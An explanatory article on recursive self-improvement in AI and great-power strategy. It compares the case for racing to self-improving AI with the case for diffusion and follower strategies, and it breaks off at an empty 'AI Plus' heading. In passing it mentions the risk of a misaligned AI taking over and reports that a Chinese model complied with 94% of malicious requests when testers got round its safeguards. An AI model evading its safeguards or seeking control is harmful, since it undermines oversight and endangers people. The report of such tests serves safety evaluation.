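# Recursive self-improvement in AI and great-power strategy

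## What recursive self-improvement means and why states care about it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. It was mostly a thought experiment for half a century, until AI companies began handing parts of their research to their own models in the mid-2020s. Governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, care because the process might turn a small technical lead into a large one, since whoever has the best AI also has the best tool for building its successor. Experts disagree about how strong this effect is, and states have to set policy despite that disagreement.

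### How companies build a frontier model, and where AI helps

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Researchers developing one think of changes to its design, data or training method and test them in experiments, usually on a smaller scale. The changes that work go into a large training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model, for customers or the company's own staff, is called inference. All of this takes computing power, or compute, and the experiments can take most of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%.

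AI helps with some of these steps much more than with others. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes research scientists from research engineers. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide how to allocate compute. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments from crashing and collect data. AI helped mostly with the engineering. It had also taken over chores that used to need human judgement, such as filtering training data and grading answers. One company employee at the workshop had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than a single person could have built.

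Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, traces the shift inside the company, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023 people did all the work. Then chatbots supplied short pieces of code for people to copy into their editors. From 2025 coding agents (models that act on a computer rather than just answer) wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 they ran code themselves and passed hours of work to other agents. By then Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it remained well behind them at choosing goals. Favaro and Clark use "closing the loop" to mean the stage in which agents build and train models on their own, which Anthropic had not reached.

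*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, splits AI's growth into three sources. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying these gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". AI that does AI research acts most directly on algorithmic efficiency, since a better training method needs no new factory. Getting more and better chips is slower because it depends on manufacturing and finance.

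### From Good's argument to today's term

The classic statement of the idea is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

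In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord spells out the chain that Good left implicit, in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker. Good gave a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last, but no reason to think that the improvements would stay large or come faster. If each improvement is half as big as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement, even if the chain continues forever.

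Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took up the argument around 2000. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, listed "recursive self-enhancement", extra hardware and the speed of transistors compared with neurons among the reasons why AI might pass far beyond the human level very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and perhaps with coining it. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky made a bolder claim in a December 2008 post, that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" when turned on itself, with almost no chance of anything like progress at a human pace.

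That claim has not held up especially well so far. Companies have run a partial loop for well over a year, and AI progress has neither stopped nor exploded. But Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that rewrites itself without human involvement, and nobody has built one yet. Genewein and colleagues expect a more ordinary outcome, because friction in finite systems usually turns explosive growth into an S-curve long before it could become infinite. They add that nobody knows at what point growth would start to slow in AI research.

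The term now has at least two meanings, and people switch between them. Ord uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. Favaro and Clark reserve it for an AI that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and they wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to the "early signs" of AI speeding up research at Anthropic. The same article reported Clark's forecast of a better than 60% chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028. People who disagree about whether RSI has begun or is years away may therefore agree on the facts and only define the term differently.

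### A loop is not an explosion

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the word where they can and define four narrower things.

In a *feedback loop*, a system's output later becomes an input to it. Almost every technology has one. For example, engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades.

AI research is *automatable* when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those human researchers make at the same cost. This definition concerns ability, so regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the job long after AI could do it.

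*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress speeds up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Companies have been adding staff and chips every year, and a speed-up caused by those additions would not qualify.

An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict sense, means that capability grows without limit in finite time. Suppose capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into two years, since 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24. If the doublings instead take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on (twelve divided by one, two, three, four, five), growth accelerates indefinitely without an explosion, because the total time has no upper bound and capability stays finite at every date. In practice, physical limits would stop either kind of growth, and in public debate people often use "explosion" loosely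 for any very fast rise.

One reason a loop might fail to accelerate is diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort, and the extra help from AI may only offset the added difficulty. Roughly speaking, the loop accelerates only if a 1% better stock of algorithms raises the pace of new discoveries by more than 1%. A tentative estimate by Cunningham and colleagues put the loop below this threshold in September 2026, but strengthening.

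The other reason is bottlenecks. If coding takes 60% of a project's time, an AI that codes instantly makes the project two and a half times as fast. Even better coding adds no further speed, because the other 40% of the work remains. This is Amdahl's law. Favaro and Clark describe a small case of it at Anthropic, where Claude produced so much code that human review became the new constraint. The bottleneck might also move. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe expected human researchers to keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do, so research would speed up a good deal but people would remain central to it. Others expected AI to break through each obstacle in turn. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, since each side can explain away the other's evidence.

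For governments, the most important complication may be that a self-improvement loop needs AI that is good at AI research, which is a fairly narrow skill. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid near-term gains are more likely on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than across all tasks. A country could therefore have an AI that is excellent at improving AI but only somewhat better than earlier systems at running a factory or planning a military campaign.

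### What is at stake for a state

Acceleration can make a lead more valuable. If one country is six months ahead of another and capability doubles once a year, the leader's best system is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If RSI cuts the doubling time to one month and the follower stays six months behind, the leader's system is 64 times as capable. This assumes that the follower cannot catch up by copying the leader's work, which is a large assumption, but the calculation illustrates why states worry about acceleration.

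Secrecy adds to the worry, because companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants broadly agreed a "major strategic surprise" was possible, in which research could speed up enormously inside a company with few outward signs until the resulting systems were deployed. The participants disagreed widely about how likely this was.

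The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called the extreme outcome a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other assets large enough for complete world domination. How large a lead that takes depends on the circumstances. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and dominating the world may be much harder than threatening destruction. A state facing nuclear-armed rivals would need a way to counter their weapons before its AI lead counted as decisive. Many leads that fall far short of this would still be worth having.

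Even a state that doubts the extreme outcome has to choose how to divide its resources between developing and deploying AI. *Development* means spending compute, talent and time on making better AI, and it includes a company's internal use of AI for AI research. *Deployment* means using existing AI for economic, military or public tasks. Anthropic has done both with the same family of models. During development, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate. It found the faulty setting in about two hours. In Project Glasswing, a deployment in cyber defence, the model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks.

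Governments also develop and deploy AI, though less directly. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman mention federal research grants that support AI development and federal agencies that have begun to adopt AI at scale. Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman built AI systems for the US government.

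The US government does not own the country's leading AI laboratories, but it steers them through export controls on chips, tax credits, permits, purchasing and officials' signals to investors. The Chinese government can set production targets and direct investment more openly. The frontier companies decide day to day how to divide compute between research and customers. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, and they depend on chip designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC. Europe has a place in this chain too. In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, one analyst advised European leaders to build on ASML, the Dutch lithography company, and Arm, the British chip designer, and to give up on total independence.

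### Three questions that divide the strategists

Adam Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power*, also written for CFR, that AI's influence on geopolitics depends on the path the technology takes. Sullivan and Feldman break the uncertainty about that path into three questions.

AI progress could accelerate towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself, or it could plateau for a long period at an impressive but uneven level. If it accelerates, even a narrow lead could prove decisive and would justify huge spending at the frontier. If it plateaus, adoption matters more. Favaro and Clark consider a plateau unlikely, and expect AI to automate much of AI development while people still set the direction. They have inside knowledge, but their company has a commercial stake in the question.

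Breakthroughs may be easy or hard to copy. A rival might steal a model's parameters, train its own model on the outputs of a better one (distillation), or find a way to get similar results from older chips. But copying would be harder if frontier capability depends on hardware, data and experienced staff that a rival cannot download.

China may be paying for enormous training runs to reach the AI frontier first, or it may be concentrating on adoption because it expects to imitate American advances cheaply once they appear.

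Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman sketch an American policy for each.

| AI progress | Copying | China | Main task for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | Costly | Racing | Mobilise on the scale of the Manhattan Project; tighten export controls to the limit |
| Accelerates | Costly | Not racing | Protect the lead, and slow down where safety requires it |
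| Accelerates | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier, and harden cyber, biological and other defences |
| Accelerates | Easy | Not racing | Hold back, or use a brief lead to build safeguards |
| Plateaus | Costly | Racing | Fund research steadily, and push adoption at home and abroad |
| Plateaus | Costly | Not racing | Spread the benefits widely and safely |
| Plateaus | Easy | Racing | Get American systems into use abroad before Chinese ones |
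| Plateaus | Easy | Not racing | Make allied systems the default infrastructure |

A policy can be essential in one scenario and nearly useless in another. Export controls, the clearest example, protect a lead that might be decisive if AI systems are hard to copy. But if AI plateaus and China can quickly replicate new systems, the controls offer little benefit and could even hinder sales of American systems abroad. Sullivan and Feldman therefore advise officials to choose the scenario they think most likely, test each policy against it, and hedge against the most dangerous of the others.

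The grid has limits, some of which Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge. The answers to its three questions are matters of degree, and they affect one another. Whether China decides to race will depend partly on how fast AI seems to be moving and how hard it looks to catch up, and American export controls affect how hard catching up is. The first question also leaves little room for a scenario that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, in which AI research accelerates sharply but the wider economy does not. Still, most disputes over AI strategy involve an unstated answer to at least one of the three questions.

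Those who expect AI progress to accelerate and advances to be hard to copy tend to want their country to reach self-improving AI first. Those who expect progress to plateau or copying to be easy would rather spread AI widely and follow the frontier. Others see recursive self-improvement itself as the greatest danger, whoever leads, and want rivals to restrain it by agreement or deterrence.

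## The case for reaching self-improving AI first

The simplest case for racing is that the first country or company to achieve RSI leaves its competitors "in the dust" (Chow, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, 2026). Both American parties favor keeping the US lead, as members of Congress showed at a June 2026 hearing (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026).

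The idea that governments should try to reach self-improving AI first is fairly recent. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, by Mateusz at Convergence Analysis, dates its rise to 2024 and attributes it mostly to two essays: *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Aschenbrenner's essay is the starker of the two, treating superintelligence as a weapon on which the survival of the democracies may depend. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes the case in more measured terms and sketches two scenarios for global AI leadership.

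The reasoning in both is much the same. AI speeds up AI research, and the leading country has the best AI for that research, so its lead widens. A wide enough lead brings military and economic superiority. It also gives the leader time to slow down when a system looks dangerous, which a country in a close race can't do without risking its position.

### How the gap widens

According to Anthropic, a country with more compute can run more experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements, each of which gets more out of the same chips. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as models take over more of the research, turning an advantage in compute into an advantage in algorithms and then a durable lead. Some observers think a shortage of chips will push Chinese companies to innovate enough to overcome it. Anthropic replies that these companies have innovated, but so far not enough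 to make up for the missing compute.

Faster progress makes a six-month lead worth more, as the earlier doubling-time example showed, but only under certain conditions. If capability, measured by, say, effective compute, triples every year, a leader six months ahead has a best system 3^0.5, or about 1.7, times as capable as the follower's. If the self-improvement loop makes progress four times as fast, capability grows 3^4 = 81-fold in a year, and the same six-month lead gives a ratio of 81^0.5 = 9.

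This result depends on when each country speeds up. If each accelerates on reaching the same level of capability, the lag stays at six months, but the capability gap widens because the leader spends those six months growing at the fast rate while the follower is still growing at the slow one. If both accelerate on the same day, perhaps because somebody publishes a better method, the ratio of their capabilities stays at 1.7 and the lag shrinks to six weeks. If only the leader accelerates, the lag grows.

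| Who speeds up fourfold | Ratio of leader to follower a year later | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.7 | 6 months |
| The leader, then the follower on reaching the same level | 9 | 6 months |
| Only the leader | 47 | 3.5 years |
| Both on the same day | 1.7 | 1.5 months |

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a project which kept its discoveries to itself would pull further and further ahead, even if AI progress were gradual and spread over many companies. In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo called this a big mistake because it confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart get further apart in metres as they accelerate, but they stay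 three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of its acceleration comes from work that also speeds up its rivals, so its lead in ideas grows a little while its lead in time shrinks a lot.

A lot depends on how much of the progress is private. Kokotajlo still thought that if a takeoff lasted several years, a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably get far enough ahead to dominate. But a leader that contributes only a small part of general progress will find it very hard to keep a three-year lead while progress elsewhere speeds up. This partly explains why advocates of racing care so much about secrecy.

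Which kind of lead matters is also unresolved. A reader of the review asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "maybe". If the ratio of capabilities decides a conflict, a follower facing a much stronger system gains little from being only six weeks behind. But a six-week lead may be too short to use if the leader needs months to build and deploy something.

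Toby Ord's paper for Forethought lists the widening gap among the dangers of RSI because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Advocates of racing agree that it has this effect, and conclude that it is therefore important to win.

### From a technical gap to superiority

The case for racing has to explain how a ninefold advantage in effective compute would become a military advantage, since the two are not equivalent. Aschenbrenner pictures superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night. If they worked on weapons, they might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would amount to twenty or thirty years of ordinary progress.

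Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the effect of such a gap. Iraq's army was roughly as large as the American-led coalition's and had had plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition beat it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while the Iraqis lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition won with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust, none of it exotic technology.

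Aschenbrenner also expects a lead of a couple of years to defeat nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and automated factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. In a very fast intelligence explosion, a lead of months might be enough. The deterrence claim is the boldest part of the case and probably the weakest, because a country would have to invent, manufacture and field several new kinds of weapon before its rival reacts. The economic claim is that once robots can do physical work, growth might reach tens of percent a year, and within a decade the leader's economy would dwarf the follower's.

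Two years later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* illustrated the point with a virtual country of 100 million geniuses. Ten million each could work on military strategy, drone building, weapons research and intelligence, with plenty left over for science. A nation three years behind such a country could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. That comparison implies a military gap of several centuries, whereas Aschenbrenner equates a similar lead with two or three decades. Both are illustrations, and the difference between them suggests how little anyone knows about how much military advantage a given lead in AI would bring.

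Kokotajlo's 2019 post comes closest to providing a historical basis for this case. Kokotajlo argues that since the Industrial Revolution, a thirty-year lead has sometimes been enough for one great power to defeat the whole world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten every country of 1910 combined. If progress runs ten to a hundred times faster, the necessary lead shrinks to between three years and about four months.

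No country got thirty years ahead. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but entrepreneurs and spies carried it abroad. Kokotajlo thinks that a single AI project leaks less than an entire economy, and points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The later correction did not change this part of the argument. Kokotajlo acknowledged, though, that it is a judgement about a handful of historical cases, and he was more worried about a misaligned AI or a company taking over than about a state doing so.

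### Anthropic's two scenarios

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic said it expected transformative AI, which it likened to a "country of geniuses in a data center", by 2028. It estimated that the best American models were then at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It wrote that "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the United States and its allies act quickly against the evasion of chip controls and the large-scale distillation of American models. If capability triples each year, a lead of that size would make the best American models 3 to 9 times as capable as the best Chinese ones. If capability triples every three months, they would be 81 to more than 6,500 times as capable.

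In the good scenario, Washington has taken this advice. American models are one to two years ahead of Chinese models in 2028, and the lead is growing. American AI runs much of the world economy. Allies join the United States because its lead makes it an attractive partner, and the larger coalition strengthens that lead. Beijing has more reason to bargain over safety and trade, and American superiority deters aggression.

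In the bad scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, helped by smuggled chips, overseas data centres and the use of American models for AI research. China gets more out of its slightly weaker models because its companies, ministries and armed forces adopt them faster. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough systems to much of the developing world, and Chinese cyber forces remain as threatening as ever, even though America developed the technology first.

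The second scenario complicates the case for racing because the United States loses ground in it while still ahead at the frontier. Anthropic calls model intelligence the most important front of the competition, but it lists three others (domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience) and rejects the picture of a race with a finish line. Its position therefore differs considerably from the pure form of the case, in which whoever starts the loop first wins everything. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in several of its recommendations, since controls on Chinese compute and distillation would hold back its competitors.

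Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding notes that in January 2025 Amodei still expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and jokes that it is "always two years away". A slip of a year or so doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, but the policy depends heavily on the date. A lead that has to last only until 2028 can justify measures with bad long-run effects, such as pushing China to build its own chip industry. If AI takes another decade to affect national power, those effects will come first. Ding bases a longer timeline on earlier general-purpose technologies like electricity, none of which could do research on its own successor, and discusses that difference only briefly.

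### Time for safety

People who are mainly afraid of AI itself sometimes support racing too, because whoever is ahead can use part of the lead to be careful. Aschenbrenner wants to be able to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or to move a large share of compute from making models more capable to making sure they can be trusted. A two-year lead leaves time for that, but Aschenbrenner expects that with a two-month lead both sides would race through the most dangerous period without stopping.

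Anthropic also argues that if Chinese companies are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It doubts that Chinese companies would be as careful if they were ahead. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In US government tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models.

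A lead does give a country time to pause, but pausing uses up the lead. If the country with a six-month lead and 81-fold annual growth pauses for three months while its rival keeps going, its advantage falls from 9-fold to 3-fold, and a six-month pause eliminates it. Unless a lead is much larger than anything either country has had so far, it can't allow a long pause and also provide the overwhelming superiority that Aschenbrenner describes. Amodei accepts a similar limit in a later essay on pacing, where he says democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

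Evidence from 2026 gives some reason to doubt that a country in the lead would slow down. In September, with members of Congress and some technology executives calling for a slower pace, President Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). His stated reason was that critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", so he was using the lead as an argument against caution. One politician's remarks don't refute the general claim that a lead makes caution more likely, since a frightened government in a close race might behave even worse. But a lead only gives a country time to work on safety, and the advocates' case also requires that its government want to use the time that way.

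In ChinAI, Ding raises a more theoretical doubt about the claim that close races are more dangerous, citing a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the model, when each team knows only its own capability, extra competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability and reduce it at high ones. Ding also warns that tighter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate on safety, particularly if verification relies on devices built into the chips.

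### What a racing state would do

Someone who accepts the whole argument would want to concentrate computing power. In Kokotajlo's model, a project discovers new ideas in proportion to the ideas it can already use, so companies that hide results from each other progress more slowly than one programme that shares everything internally. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people at all kinds of tasks). Aschenbrenner wants the biggest data centres built in the United States, and warns against building them in dictatorships that readily offer funding.

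Aschenbrenner considers guarding model weights and research secrets the most urgent step. A rival that steals an automated AI researcher can start its own self-improvement loop from the same point, and may finish first if it is less careful. Amodei's proposals for domestic regulation would require companies to meet strong security standards for their weights, test their defences regularly and work with the government against major attackers.

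The state would also deny chips to its rivals. Anthropic asks for more enforcement against smuggling, limits on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and tighter rules on chipmaking equipment. Amodei would build a coalition of democracies whose members share chips and equipment freely and withhold them from outsiders. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would.

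Finally, the argument is a reason to prioritise development over early use. Compute used to serve customers is unavailable for experiments, and every released model gives rivals something to copy. Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies "going quiet" at some point, funded by investors or governments and keeping their innovations secret. Few advocates want to go that far now. Anthropic wants Americans to adopt AI quickly and the government to promote AI exports, partly because revenue pays for the next generation of chips.

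### Does racing create the race?

Mateusz separates the case for racing into four claims that advocates tend not to distinguish. The first is that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that it would be good for the United States to have one. The third is that the United States can get one soon enough to make the pursuit worthwhile. The fourth is that racing remains the best policy even after other countries react. Public argument is mostly about the fourth claim, with the other three assumed.

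Mateusz worries most about how China would react. Most critics of racing believe that China was not trying to build this kind of AI and might start if the United States did, which would make the policy a self-fulfilling prophecy. The journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission's report cited no evidence that Beijing intended to use artificial general intelligence to gain a decisive advantage. If no country can gain such an advantage, China and the United States could both end up with more dangerous weapons and no more security, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

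Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A country could lead in cyber offence, robotics or factory automation without leading in the others, and one month's best model might be second-best the next. A lead matters when it gives one side a specific capability that the other can't counter. Advocates would have a much stronger case if they specified the capability, how large the gap must be and how long it must last.

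Advocates of reaching self-improving AI first are also vague about what to do with a lead. Mateusz points out that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in the early nuclear age but never attacked Moscow to preserve its lead. If the leader is unwilling to use force, its advantage may not hold a rival back for long. Amodei does propose that the democratic coalition combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI. Aschenbrenner would wait until an American victory was certain, then promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on proliferation. Both plans depend on China accepting permanent second place without a fight.

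A two-year lead that makes the leader feel safe enough to slow down may also frighten the follower into acting. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it has little time left to respond, and cites an analysis in which Chinese leaders move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage becomes permanent. Aschenbrenner concedes much of this, and expects each side to have strong incentives to disable the other's data centres during the critical period.

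Advocates usually reply that China would race anyway, so American restraint would only give China the lead. There is some evidence for this. Chow reports that Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a state-backed technology forum in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year and that her team could already see a practical path to it. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), by November the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

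Other evidence points the other way. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing in other areas of AI progress because of constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy priorities. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but did not call for a slowdown.

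Chinese companies would probably work on self-improving AI whatever Washington did, if only because it would make their research cheaper. It's much less clear that the Chinese state would start a crash programme to reach it first. The statements from Chinese developers also came after two years of loud American talk about winning, so they can't show what China would have done without it. The reply also leaves out how hard China would race. Even if China would race in any case, an American Manhattan Project could make it race faster, with more state money and less attention to safety.

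## The case for spreading AI widely and following the frontier

Perhaps Beijing hasn't started a crash programme because it would be a poor use of money. Analysts in both countries have argued that a state gains power from AI mainly by using it in factories, hospitals, offices and armies. If so, being a few months behind the frontier does little harm. Followers should also never fall very far behind, since they can rent the leader's latest model, copy it or learn from it.

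### Power comes from use

*Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), from the large US research organisation RAND, argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. It describes a marathon in which countries compete to get AI into wide use, whereas national security circles in Washington tend to picture a sprint to a clear finish line, the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), which one country will cross within a few years. The paper's main proposal is a national strategy for AI diffusion. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, also compares the competition to a marathon and argues that the United States won't win just because OpenAI's models beat DeepSeek's on capability tests.

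Much of the theory comes from Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who criticised Anthropic's 2028 scenarios. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the subject of Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), argues that leadership depends more on how widely a country spreads new technology through its economy than on the usual explanation, in which a country invents a new industry and grows rich by dominating it for a while. This applies above all to general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers, which almost every industry can use. Most of the gain arrives late, after thousands of firms have reorganised their work.

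The second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, best fits the theory. British engineers had invented many of the basic machine tools, and Germany led the world in chemistry. The United States was behind both in science, but by 1914 it had the strongest economy. American firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges had also trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who could adapt the new methods to each factory's products.

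Electricity shows why the gains take so long. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but productivity in American factories didn't jump until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. A country that was two years late in building generators could easily have made up the time by redesigning its factories sooner.

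A few industrial revolutions can't prove much. The United States also had a huge domestic market, cheap land, plentiful coal and millions of immigrants, so it might have overtaken Britain even with mediocre engineering colleges. But its rise does show that a country can become the leading economic power without leading in science.

This history suggests that a government might spend its money training many people to fit existing models to a hospital or a machine shop, rather than competing for a few hundred elite researchers. It would also help small firms that can't afford an AI department, set technical standards so that one firm's solution works for another, and get its own agencies to adopt AI early. Most of these programmes would still be worthwhile if AI progress slowed, unlike a giant data centre built to win an AI race.

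Some supporters of diffusion still want to compete at the frontier. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, and Jim Mitre of RAND, lists five races between the United States and China. One is to innovate. Three others concern the use of AI in national security organisations, its use in the economy, and which AI systems the rest of the world adopts. Kahl and Mitre think that being first to the frontier isn't enough, which is much easier to defend than the stronger claim that it doesn't matter.

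In testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) distinguished a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to spread the technology it has, and concluded that by the second measure China is far from being a science and technology superpower. Americans often assume the opposite, that China would win a contest of adoption. The theory therefore doesn't imply that China is ahead, and under it, it would even be good news for Washington if China had impressive laboratories but struggled to get their products into ordinary firms.

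The testimony is three years old, though, and China has since made adoption a national priority. Harvard's D3, a digital research institute, summarises a more recent analysis that calls the Chinese approach "diffusion-forward", with AI going into many sectors and production stages of the physical economy. But this describes a strategy, and official enthusiasm for it is weak evidence that it has raised output.

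### Building on the leader's model

Adoption matters most if the leader can't pull far ahead in the meantime. The economics researcher Parker Whitfill gives a simple reason to think that self-improving AI won't give the leader such an advantage. In his example, OpenAI builds GPT-6, which helps to build GPT-7, which helps to build GPT-8. A competitor then gets access to GPT-8 and uses it to build GPT-9. The competitor has skipped the cost of developing GPT-7 and GPT-8 and now has the lead.

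The example reverses the usual argument for racing. If the current model already has most of the skill needed to build the next one, then anyone who has the current model has most of what they need. A follower only has to take the last step of a process that the leader paid for in full. Self-improvement could then make it easier to catch up, because a good automated researcher replaces the experienced staff whom a follower would otherwise take years to train.

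But the leader has GPT-8 too, and has it first. Suppose each side needs six months to build a new version with the help of the previous one, and the leader releases each version three months after finishing it. The follower then starts and finishes GPT-9 three months after the leader does. It overtakes only if the leader stalls or works more slowly. Otherwise it stays three months behind indefinitely, at a much lower total cost, which would be an excellent bargain for a country that cares mostly about adoption.

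A fixed three-month lag puts the follower further behind once the loop speeds up. If a new version takes only one month, the follower is three versions behind. If the leader never releases its best model, the follower has to build with whatever models it can get. So the argument depends on access to the best models, and each way of getting access has drawbacks.

Renting the leader's model is the easiest way for a follower to use it, but the leader can close accounts, limit usage, or ban customers from using the model to build competing systems. Usage limits would hurt a follower badly if automated research takes a lot of inference. Stealing the parameters avoids these restrictions, provided the thief has enough chips to run the model at scale. Distillation needs only the model's outputs, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of it. A distilled model may copy the original's answers without revealing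 how the original was trained. OpenAI hides its reasoning models' full chains of thought partly to make copying harder.

Even perfect access would leave a gap in compute. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America had about ten times as much compute as China, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. An automated researcher still has to run experiments, which use most of a lab's research compute. A follower with the same AI researcher but a tenth of the chips would probably take longer to develop each new version, so its lag would grow. Whitfill's example best fits a rival company that has plenty of chips but is short of ideas, which is nearly the opposite of China's position.

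### AI Plus

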